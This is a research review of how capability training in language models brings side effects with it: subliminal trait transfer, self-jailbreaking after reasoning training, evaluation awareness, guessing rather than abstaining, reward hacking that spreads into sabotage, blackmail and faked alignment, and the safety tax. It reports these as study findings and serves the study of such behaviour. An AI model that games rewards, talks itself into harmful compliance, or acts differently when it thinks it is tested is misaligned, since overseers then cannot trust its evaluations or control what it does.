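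Transfer also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. The rank of the additions limits how many independent directions they can take. In Nief and colleagues' Qwen experiments, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both effects faded at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. This may be because a restricted update has to use one change for many purposes, while a less restricted one can learn the numbers separately. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a much smaller Pythia model, so transfer does not require LoRA.

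Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often depends on the system prompt, in which case the student has acquired a habit tied to one context rather than a disposition. One student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present and in 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

Each training example contributes very little to the trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually require tens of thousands of examples. Liu and colleagues scored each number sequence by how much more probable it was under the biased system prompt than under neutral prompts. These scores correlated only weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with the effect of a single training step on the trait. Over 200 steps, the average scores of ten groups of examples correlated with the resulting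 change at 0.77 to 0.85. Small effects evidently accumulate, though averaging within groups also removes noise, which explains some of the higher correlation.

Liu and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss whenever the student moved too far along the trait's direction. Misaligned answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, and accuracy on the number task dropped only slightly. The student could evidently do the task acceptably without most of the trait. It may still have reproduced the teacher's exact number patterns less well, but task accuracy would barely measure that.

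### Separating the teacher from the data

In the number experiment, the teacher's text is both the training data and the target the student learns to imitate, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of data matters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated these roles in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on narrow harmful data, then trained aligned students on harmless prompts in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, the teacher still writes the answers, but the student learns to match its probabilities for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher only supplies the probability it gives each token the student chose.

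The table shows the rate of misaligned but coherent answers for students based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

| Training method | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The mathematics set was more than six times as large but passed on far less misalignment, so the data strongly affect how much transfers. The teacher mostly determines where the misalignment appears. In another experiment with Qwen3-14B, students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers to 61.5–65.2% of medical tutoring prompts, whichever of two models had written the training answers. Students of a teacher misaligned on sports summaries gave misaligned answers to 5.0–8.5% of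 those prompts.

The on-policy result is surprising because the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. When Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before each update, the misalignment rate after three passes was about the same, which suggests that the training does more than reinforce the few bad answers the student already gives.

Distillation is a less clean test than training on numbers, however, because the teacher's probabilities can reveal the trait even when the text does not. When Tang and colleagues distilled a preference for bears but left 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, though not to zero. Their student models also acquired preferences from different models about as readily as from copies of themselves, which suggests that much of this transfer does not depend on closely matched weights.

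Askin and colleagues used the same approach to study emergent misalignment, training models directly on harmful answers in three subjects and four kinds of task, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject with the same task than to a new task in the same subject. In an artificial language with six tasks, it also spread further from tasks the model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task may use the same computations across subjects. If so, greater skill could broaden side effects, but six tasks are too few to establish this.

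The misalignment in the mathematics results came from the teachers, although a developer who looked only at the training text might attribute it to learning mathematics. Off-policy distillation from a misaligned teacher left students with a misalignment rate of 21.8%, even when the text consisted of the problems' reference solutions. The teachers were misaligned before the students saw any problems, and when Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher, the same kind of data made misaligned students safer. Subliminal learning can move a trait between models through their weights without meaningful data, but the trait has to exist already. To test whether learning a skill can create a trait, researchers need a source of training that has no such trait to pass on, such as a program that checks whether answers are correct.

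## What capability training does to unrewarded dispositions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers and supplies the reward, is the cleanest test of whether learning a skill can create a disposition. Most of the striking results, however, come from models that learned skills in other ways, either by imitating another model's solutions or by training on rewards they could also earn by cheating. The cases below differ in how well they meet the four conditions for a byproduct: the training did not reward the disposition, the training caused the change, the disposition depends on a mechanism shared with the capability, and the evidence rules out other explanations.

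### Harmful requests after reasoning training

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. The usual explanation is that the model forgets, because the new training changes weights that its refusals depend on. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), Yong and Bach studied the problem in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

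Yong and Bach tested open models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, whose developers had trained them to reason about mathematics, code or other technical problems. They sent each model the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Another language model rated the final answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and Yong and Bach used a threshold of 2 for counting an answer as harmful. The models gave harmful answers to under 5% of the requests before the reasoning training and to 60–95% afterwards.

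In 20–60% of the harmful answers, the chain of thought contained a passage justifying compliance with the request. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They did not find its typical phrases in the 1,000 training examples of s1.1, one of the model families they studied, so the models probably did not copy the passages from that data.

To find what had changed in the 7-billion-weight reasoning model s1.1, researchers looked for a direction in the activations that represents compliance. They gave the original model system prompts that told it either to comply or to refuse, collected its responses to 100 questions, and took the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt. On the StrongREJECT requests, the original model's activations pointed strongly away from this direction, while the reasoning model's pointed along it. The two models differed mainly in the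 later layers.

Yong and Bach also tested the effect of the self-jailbreaking sentences. They stopped the model after such a sentence, had it rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained self-jailbreaking, and compared the two versions. In 102 examples, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered a similar score for perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1. This is good evidence that self-jailbreaking sentences push the model towards complying as it writes an answer, but it does not explain why training on mathematics made them common.

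Yong and Bach retrained the s1.1 model from the same starting point, adding safety examples to its 1,000 technical ones. With as few as 50 safety examples, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe answers still contained self-jailbreaking passages, but these no longer led it to comply.

Whether training rewarded harmful compliance depends on how one describes the disposition. Nothing in the data favoured answering harmful requests specifically, but if every example shows a question followed by an attempt to answer it, training rewards answering whatever the user asks. Harmful compliance could be that habit applied to new requests.

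The evidence for the second condition is stronger. The change was very large and appeared in several model families. Some of it may come from the answer format, since a model cannot persuade itself through written reasoning if it does not write any. Yong and Bach cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models became much safer when forced to answer without thinking. The disposition seems to need both the new weights and the chance to reason before answering.

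Yong and Bach argue that forgetting cannot be the cause because the models still recognised harm. When asked to classify the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe, the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. But every request in that benchmark is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The chains of thought are better evidence, because they correctly described the request as harmful in over 85% of self-jailbreaking cases.

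Even so, a model can forget a habit of refusing without forgetting what is harmful. One would expect the rapid recovery after 50 examples if training had weakened the habit but left the knowledge intact. To rule out forgetting, researchers would have to train the same model for as long on text that teaches no reasoning. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that such training would cause at least part of the damage.

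Imitation is another possible cause. Some of the models in the study learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Askin and colleagues found that student models picked up misalignment from a misaligned teacher even through mathematics problems, so if DeepSeek-R1 was permissive, its students might have become permissive in the same way.

### Learning from rewards instead of solutions

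Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without giving it a teacher's solutions to imitate. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five sets of harmful requests to test models before and after this training, and other models before and after training on solutions to imitate. On average, imitation raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3. They conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards preserves safety.

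The starting models differ in ways that are not visible in the average. The table shows the rate of harmful answers on the largest of the five sets, which has 1,000 requests.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (first method) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (second method) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
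| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a model that already answered most harmful requests, so it had little safety to lose. The 32-billion-parameter model started out safer and became somewhat worse. The rate at which it answered harmful requests rose by 5.8 points, almost four times the standard error of the difference, although the rate hardly changed on the four smaller sets of requests. This is one training run among several, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it is a reason to doubt that the effect is exactly zero.

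The amount of training also matters. Cho and colleagues stopped their own runs early and report that reasoning ability stayed the same or improved modestly. A run that teaches a model little should have few side effects. A fair comparison of the two methods would use models that gained the same amount of skill.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They assume that training maximises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The best possible model then multiplies the original probability of each kind of answer by

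w = exp(success rate / β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. For any given prompt, the share of safe answers changes by at most

|Cov(safety, w)| / average of w

where Cov is the covariance across the original model's answers. This resembles a correlated response in breeding, because safety changes only if safe answers succeed more or less often than unsafe ones. Suppose half of the answers to a problem include a warning and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half do not and succeed 60% of the time. If β is 0.5, the share with a warning falls from 50% to 40%, although the reward takes no account of warnings.

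A reward for correct mathematics is the same for every answer to a harmful request, so the covariance is zero and the theory predicts no change. But this result assumes that the model can adjust its answers to each prompt separately, which means setting the kernel between different prompts to zero in the first-order formula for gradient steps. The theory therefore leaves out shared weights, through which training on mathematics might alter refusals.

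The experiments are informative even without the theory, and they conflict with part of Yong and Bach's account. Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in UniReason and Nemotron models, which they describe as trained only with reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models, requests and judges, and nobody has run both sets of tests on the same checkpoints. Cho and colleagues found that s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 20–50% of requests, depending on the set of requests, while Yong and Bach report 60–95% for reasoning models. Differences in measurement therefore probably explain some of the disagreement.

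### Misalignment that comes from the judge

Measurement is a bigger problem when researchers look for broad misalignment after harmless fine-tuning. In a project described on an online forum, students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including customer-support conversations and fiction. They asked each model 48 open-ended questions, 15 times each, and graded the answers with the method Betley and colleagues had used for emergent misalignment. Several models appeared to have become misaligned.

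When the students read the answers, they found that many of those the judge had marked as misaligned showed only that a model had carried the style of its training data into the wrong setting. A model trained to write database queries had answered personal questions with database queries, and one trained on fiction had answered a serious question about scuba diving in rambling, story-like prose.

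The students then gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to disregard this kind of carry-over. Most of the apparent misalignment disappeared. A little remained on some types of question after training on finance and fiction.

This is a reasonable objection to measurements of misalignment, but the new instructions could also lead a judge to excuse too much. The customer-support model told a user that it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The students attributed this to ignorance, and they may well be right, but the answer could kill someone. A safety test should therefore count it, though a test for a malicious disposition should not. Researchers can separate the two by grading harm and intent separately and reading a sample of the answers themselves.

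The same problem may explain part of the misalignment that other teams found after training on secure code or highly rated chemistry answers. Neither gradient spillover nor persona features explained that misalignment well. The problem is less likely to explain Yong and Bach's main result, because their benchmark consists of requests for help with specific harmful acts, and a change of style alone would not turn a refusal into usable instructions. Their threshold was low, though, so they could still have counted some half-hearted answers as harmful.

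### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it expects a test will look safer than it is. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose while OpenAI's o3 was undergoing reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

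Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined why the model came to mention oversight more often. Alignment tests in training can't explain the rise, because there were none. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it either, because in one test, about falsifying records, such mentions became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also got little better at telling real conversations from tests when asked directly, so it seems to have become more inclined to bring up oversight.

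Some researchers treat evaluation awareness as part of a wider habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might score or monitor a task when the task doesn't mention scoring or monitoring. For example, a model working on a programming problem might wonder whether hidden tests will check its solution. Metagaming increased on both capability and alignment tests.

Metagaming could plausibly have earned reward. If a program runs hidden tests on a model's code, a model that thinks about what those tests might cover will sometimes handle a case it would otherwise have missed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is widely useful for getting high rewards. In support of this, *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model came to favour hints about what would be rewarded over direct instructions during capability training. The reward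 probably did not come from cheating, because successful cheating stayed very rare during the relevant part of o3's training.

The narrower habit of thinking about alignment tests is harder to explain as useful. Mentions of alignment tests stayed at zero throughout on capability tests, which presumably resemble the training tasks, so training can hardly have rewarded them there. Training may have rewarded the general habit of thinking about graders, and its application to alignment tests may be a side effect. As with the frog and the fly, one description of the habit fails the first condition and the other passes it.

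OpenAI could settle much of this from its own training records. The training program usually scores several attempts at each problem. If attempts that mention the grader score higher than other attempts at the same problem, training rewarded the habit, if only because it accompanied something useful. If they score the same, the habit probably spread for another reason. The published analysis does not include this comparison.

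One experiment does show that the habit responds to incentives. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment, and evaluation awareness in this test rose as training progressed. It did not rise in the same way when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would prevent deployment. A general drift in vocabulary would have affected both versions, so it does not explain the difference.

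Misconduct did not consistently rise with metagaming. In the test that gave the model a chance to falsify a survey about its wish for power, misaligned actions were common from the start and showed no significant net change during capability training. In the test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of answers and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8% between the end of capability training and the release of o3. Safety training took place in that interval, so capability training alone cannot account for the increase. The researchers found no malicious persona of the kind Wang and colleagues had described, and no misaligned answers on some of the tests where others had found emergent misalignment. These are useful null results for a large model, although they come from a company studying its own product.

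Open models let outsiders follow the change stage by stage. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared two models that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model that was trained longer mentions being tested about twice as often. To find out when this habit developed, they gave earlier versions 444 harmful requests and had a judge check eight responses per request for such mentions.

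At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the chains of thought mentioned a test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate sharply, direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowered it, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about half on average over the whole stage. The first rise came from the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-R1 had written the example answers, and 21% of those that Bharadwaj and Kirk checked mentioned a test. The model was learning to imitate these answers, so evaluation awareness was not a byproduct at that stage.

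They attribute the fall during DPO to the data as well, because only 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a test. A commenter on their post objected that DPO depends on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and only 1.6% of the rejected answers mentioned one. By that reasoning, DPO should have increased the habit. Ren and Sutherland's experiments suggest a possible explanation, since DPO made even the preferred answers less probable in them, but nobody has tested whether that happened here.

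The later rise is more relevant to capability training. The developers have not released the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot check whether answers that mentioned a test scored better. Reinforcement learning may also have revived a habit the model had learned from DeepSeek-R1 during the earlier fine-tuning. In that case, correlated data would explain where the habit came from, and reinforcement learning would explain only how common it became.

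*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) provides some evidence about the mechanism. The study used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations gave a direction for evaluation. In OLMo, supervised fine-tuning changed this direction considerably, but the later stages barely changed it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between any two of the later versions. Meanwhile, the share of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 3.8% after DPO to 6.1% in the final reasoning model.

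This fits the finding for o3 that the model's inclination changed more than its ability. Heidari and colleagues also found that adding the direction to the activations made the models mention tests more often. But on individual prompts, the strength of the direction barely predicted whether a model would mention a test, and for most models it did no better than a random direction, so it is doubtful that this direction accounts for the increase during reinforcement learning. The study did not examine whether the direction also contributes to mathematics or coding.

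### Guessing instead of abstaining

Reasoning training can also make a model less likely to say that it cannot answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, wrote mathematics problems that are unsolvable because information is missing or ambiguous. They found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models correctly pointed this out by more than 80%, and that the models instead gave confident, made-up answers.

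The reward favors guessing, although guessing at unanswerable problems looks like a side effect because training contained none. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it does not know. Training makes guessing more likely each time a guess succeeds, but never reinforces abstaining.

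A different reward would change this. If a wrong answer cost c points and abstaining cost nothing, guessing would pay only when the chance of being right exceeded

c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with no penalty it is zero. Training with the usual reward therefore selects for guessing on hard but solvable problems, and the model carries the habit over to problems with no solution. Persistence spread in the same way in the invented example of the model that would not stop. The first condition holds only if we define the disposition narrowly, as guessing on unanswerable questions.

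A remedy tested by Shi, Zhao and Song supports this reading. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for recognising them, it mostly recovered its tendency to abstain, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to factual questions outside mathematics. This suggests that abstaining in different subjects depends on something shared, but it does not show that guessing shares a mechanism with mathematical skill, which the third condition requires.

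*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends rewarding well-judged abstention as well as correctness. It attributes the problem to what developers reward, and that seems right in this case.

*Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training*, a conference paper on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also found that fine-tuning on mathematics data made the model hallucinate more without making it malicious. With medical data, hallucination increased first and malicious answers followed 18 to 22 checkpoints later. The researchers varied how misaligned their datasets were, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on sound mathematics. It does show that hallucination can increase without a malicious persona following.

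### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task the reward was supposed to measure. A model might make a program exit before the tests run, so that the scoring program records no failures. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to do this in coding environments from the company's production training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

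The reward favoured the hacks, so hacking was not a byproduct. Sabotaging research and cooperating with criminals earned no reward. In Sober's terms, there was selection for hacking and selection of these other behaviours, which makes this the clearest case of unrewarded dispositions following from reinforcement learning. It is less clearly a case of capability training, because part of what the model learned was how to cheat.

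Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described the available hacks in the system prompt. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. The researchers measured misalignment with ten scores, eight from simulated conversations and two from invented office scenarios. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague to gain influence.

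Misalignment rose as models learned to hack, and it did not rise in runs where they never learned to. Models trained in a version of the environment without the loopholes were also much less misaligned than those that hacked. That control may be weaker than it looks, because if the tests in the repaired version were still wrong, the model could rarely have earned a reward and would have learned little. A better control would have correct tests and no loopholes, so that the model could earn as much reward by solving the tasks as the others did by hacking.

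Both teams favour the explanation that models associate cheating with being a bad character, much as in the persona account of emergent misalignment. The main evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which the researchers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacks as much, but its misalignment score is about the same as that of models that never learned to hack. The behaviour and the reward are unchanged, so the difference must come from what the hack implies about the model. Betley and colleagues found a similar result in a control where the insecure code was for a security class.

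Jose and Stastny then tried to remove the association before the model learned to hack. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards, its answers described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. Yet after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than models without the document training. The four runs with this training had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without it. If the training made no difference, the chance of its runs getting the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

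So the association does not depend on the opinions a model expresses. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment while changing what the model said about it. The prepared model also scored worse on the blackmail scenario before any reinforcement learning, so the documents themselves had side effects.

Other replications have been less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, studied OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. Most learned to reward hack, and some also became misaligned, mainly in the blackmail and colleague scenarios. The misalignment varied between models and runs, and was minimal in the largest model. Inoculation prompting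 had no measurable benefit in their experiments.

Another group reported a null result on an online forum. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in many different coding environments with loopholes, without telling the models about the hacks. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated in some new environments, but their misalignment hardly changed on tests modelled on Anthropic's. Fine-tuning on bad examples could make both models broadly misaligned, so they were not immune to the effect.

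The group suggests that a model trained in varied environments learns a set of separate tricks, while one trained on a few simple loopholes learns that it is a cheat. Telling models about reward hacking in advance may also make them more likely to form that association. The group concedes that its training may have been too short or too focused on software. A commenter added that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment this way had failed and were never published. If so, the published record makes the effect look more reliable than it is.

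Correlated data is a serious rival explanation for the hacking itself. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built an environment in which a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed it, and later reinforcement learning made tampering more common and spread it to other kinds of task. A developer who looked only at the reinforcement learning would blame the reward for behavior the model had first learned from the examples. But such examples would not explain the sabotage unless they contained sabotage too.

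### Which conditions the cases meet

| Case | Not rewarded | Caused by the training | Shared mechanism | Rivals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance after imitating solutions | Depends on the description | Yes | Not shown | No: forgetting, teacher's influence |
| Harmful compliance after reinforcement learning | Yes | Disputed, perhaps slight | Not measured | No: forgetting |
| Evaluation awareness in o3 | Only on the narrow description | Probably | Not measured | No: usefulness |
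| Guessing on unanswerable problems | No | Yes | Not measured | No: usefulness |
| Sabotage after reward hacking | Yes | Yes in some models, no in others | Indirect evidence | Partly |

Sabotage after reward hacking comes closest to meeting all four, but that training rewarded cheating. Harmful compliance after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would be the purest example of a byproduct, though its effect is the smallest and least certain. Large side effects have so far appeared mainly where the training data or the reward contained something besides the skill.

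The third condition is most often missing. None of these studies located the weights or activations that produce the gain in skill and then tested whether the disposition depends on them. Yong and Bach came closest with their compliance direction. Their retrained model scored lower on it but kept its mathematical ability, which suggests that the skill does not depend on compliance. Orgad and colleagues found that a small set of weights matters much more to harmful responses than to ordinary skills. This also makes a shared mechanism less likely for harmful compliance, though they did not study weights that change during capability training.

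OLMo's published checkpoints would let researchers test directly whether evaluation awareness shares a mechanism with gains in mathematics. They could compare two checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage, find the changed weights that account for most of the gain in mathematics, and reset those weights to their earlier values. If mentions of being tested fell along with the mathematics score, and fell much less when the researchers reversed an equal amount of change in other weights, the two would share a mechanism. If only the mathematics score fell, the awareness must have come from changes to other weights.

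## Whether the side effect can be separated from the gain

Two behaviours can share a mechanism and still be separable, because further training may improve one without changing the other. A developer who discovers an unwanted side effect needs to know whether different training could have produced the same gain without it.

### Unavoidable and unopposed side effects

A mutation is antagonistically pleiotropic if it improves one trait and worsens another, even if some other mutation could have brought the same benefit without the harm. For networks, it is more useful to adopt a stricter definition, under which a gain and a loss are antagonistic only if no setting of the network's weights gives the gain without the loss. The best achievable combinations form a trade-off frontier, along which improving one trait worsens the other. A side effect that is not antagonistic in this sense can still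 last indefinitely if nothing in training opposes it.

In the earlier two-weight model, the side effect may or may not be separable from the gain. Training on the input (1, 0) alone left the output for (0.6, 0.8) at 0.6, but the weights (1, −0.75) gave the correct outputs, 1 and 0, so the side effect remained only because training did not penalize it. If the second input is (2, 0) instead, its output is always twice the first, so no weights can give 1 and 0. The smallest possible total squared error is then 0.8, with w₁ at 0.2. This error is unavoidable only in this network, since an extra weight that responded to the second input alone would remove the conflict.

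Missing information can also create a real trade-off. A model that cannot tell a user's correct claims from false ones can accept more of the correct ones only by accepting more of the false ones too, whatever its weights. This may partly explain why Shapira and colleagues found sycophancy so closely tied to accepting valid corrections.

One model that has the gain without the loss is enough to refute antagonism, but repeated failures to produce one do not prove it. Breeders face the same problem when they look for pea plants with mixed traits. The model without the loss must also have as large a gain as the original model, because a method that teaches less will usually have fewer side effects too.

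### Weak selection on rare situations

Williams's explanation of ageing suggests how an avoidable side effect can survive. Selection hardly opposes damage in late life because few animals live long enough to suffer it. Rare situations have a similarly small influence on training, since the average loss changes by

Σ (share of training inputs) × (change in loss on those inputs)

Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.01 on ordinary inputs and raises it by 5 on a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up one input in 1,000, the average loss falls by about 0.005, so training favours the update. If it makes up one in 100, the average loss rises by 0.04, and training works against it. If the rare kind never appears, the damage doesn't affect the average, however large it is.

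This parallel is an interpretation, and it fails in several respects. Late-acting mutations do limited harm in the wild because few animals reach old age, but a situation that never appears in training may be common in use. A developer can also restore the missing pressure with little data, as Yong and Bach did with 50 safety examples, while a wild population cannot restore it by choosing to live longer. Williams's mutations spread because they bring an early benefit, but some untested behaviours of a network may change without helping anything. This is closer to Medawar's theory that harmful late-acting mutations accumulate by chance.

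Even in Williams's mutations, the early benefit may not require the late damage. Another mutation might bring the same benefit without the damage, but selection would favour it only slightly over the harmful one. Researchers can test whether a network's side effect is similarly separable by training against it and measuring what happens to the gain.

### The safety tax

Safety training provides many such tests, because developers often apply it to models that have already learned to reason. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance did not drop. The definition compares two versions of one model, so a positive tax does not by itself mean the drop was unavoidable.

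Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it in the reasoning model s1.1-32B. They fine-tuned the model for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed passage of thinking followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning followed by an answer. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

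| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But training on DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training, which suggests a problem with the examples. The examples paired refusals with brief thinking, so the model may have learned to think briefly about everything. In biological terms, that would be linkage, because the two habits appeared together in the data.

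The smaller loss with SafeChain fits this explanation, although SafeChain left the model much less safe than DirectRefusal did. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance, so brevity alone may not be the cause.

In another of Huang and colleagues' results, SafeChain training made the model LIMO32B worse on both capability and safety. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The trained model is therefore not on the trade-off frontier.

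In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared several ways of making reasoning models safer. In their reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own responses to harmful prompts and another model scored them. The table shows two of their safety scores, which range from 0 to 1 (higher is safer), and the unweighted average of their four reasoning benchmark scores.

| Model and training | AttaQ safety | AIR-Bench safety | Average reasoning |
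|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5% |
| Fine-tuned on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| Fine-tuned on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuned on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 64.7% |
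| Fine-tuned on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5% |

The choice of dataset made at least as much difference as reinforcement learning, whose advantage Jia and colleagues emphasise. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 roughly doubled both safety scores of the DeepSeek model without lowering its average reasoning score. Reinforcement learning then did slightly better on both. The model kept its reasoning skill in both cases, which is strong evidence against strict antagonism between reasoning and refusing harmful requests.

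Their explanation for the difference between the methods is less convincing. They measured how uncertain the model was at words such as "wait" and "but", where its reasoning may change course. On the mathematics benchmark AIME 2024, this uncertainty fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after fine-tuning on STAR-1 but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They argue that fine-tuning therefore restricts exploration and harms reasoning. But the fine-tuned model scored 46.9% on that benchmark, slightly above the original model's 46.3%.

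A small loss may remain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the remedies it reviews reduce the tax without quite removing it. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA score by 1.2 points, though its average score rose. That drop is about two questions on a 198-question test, so it could easily be noise.

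Another possible remedy is to average a model's weights from before and after safety training. The survey describes work by Lin and colleagues in which averaging did better than the alternatives they tried. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that it did not reduce forgetting even in the simple case of merging two networks. The average is only one of many possible settings of the weights, so its failure is weak evidence that no better setting exists.

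### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

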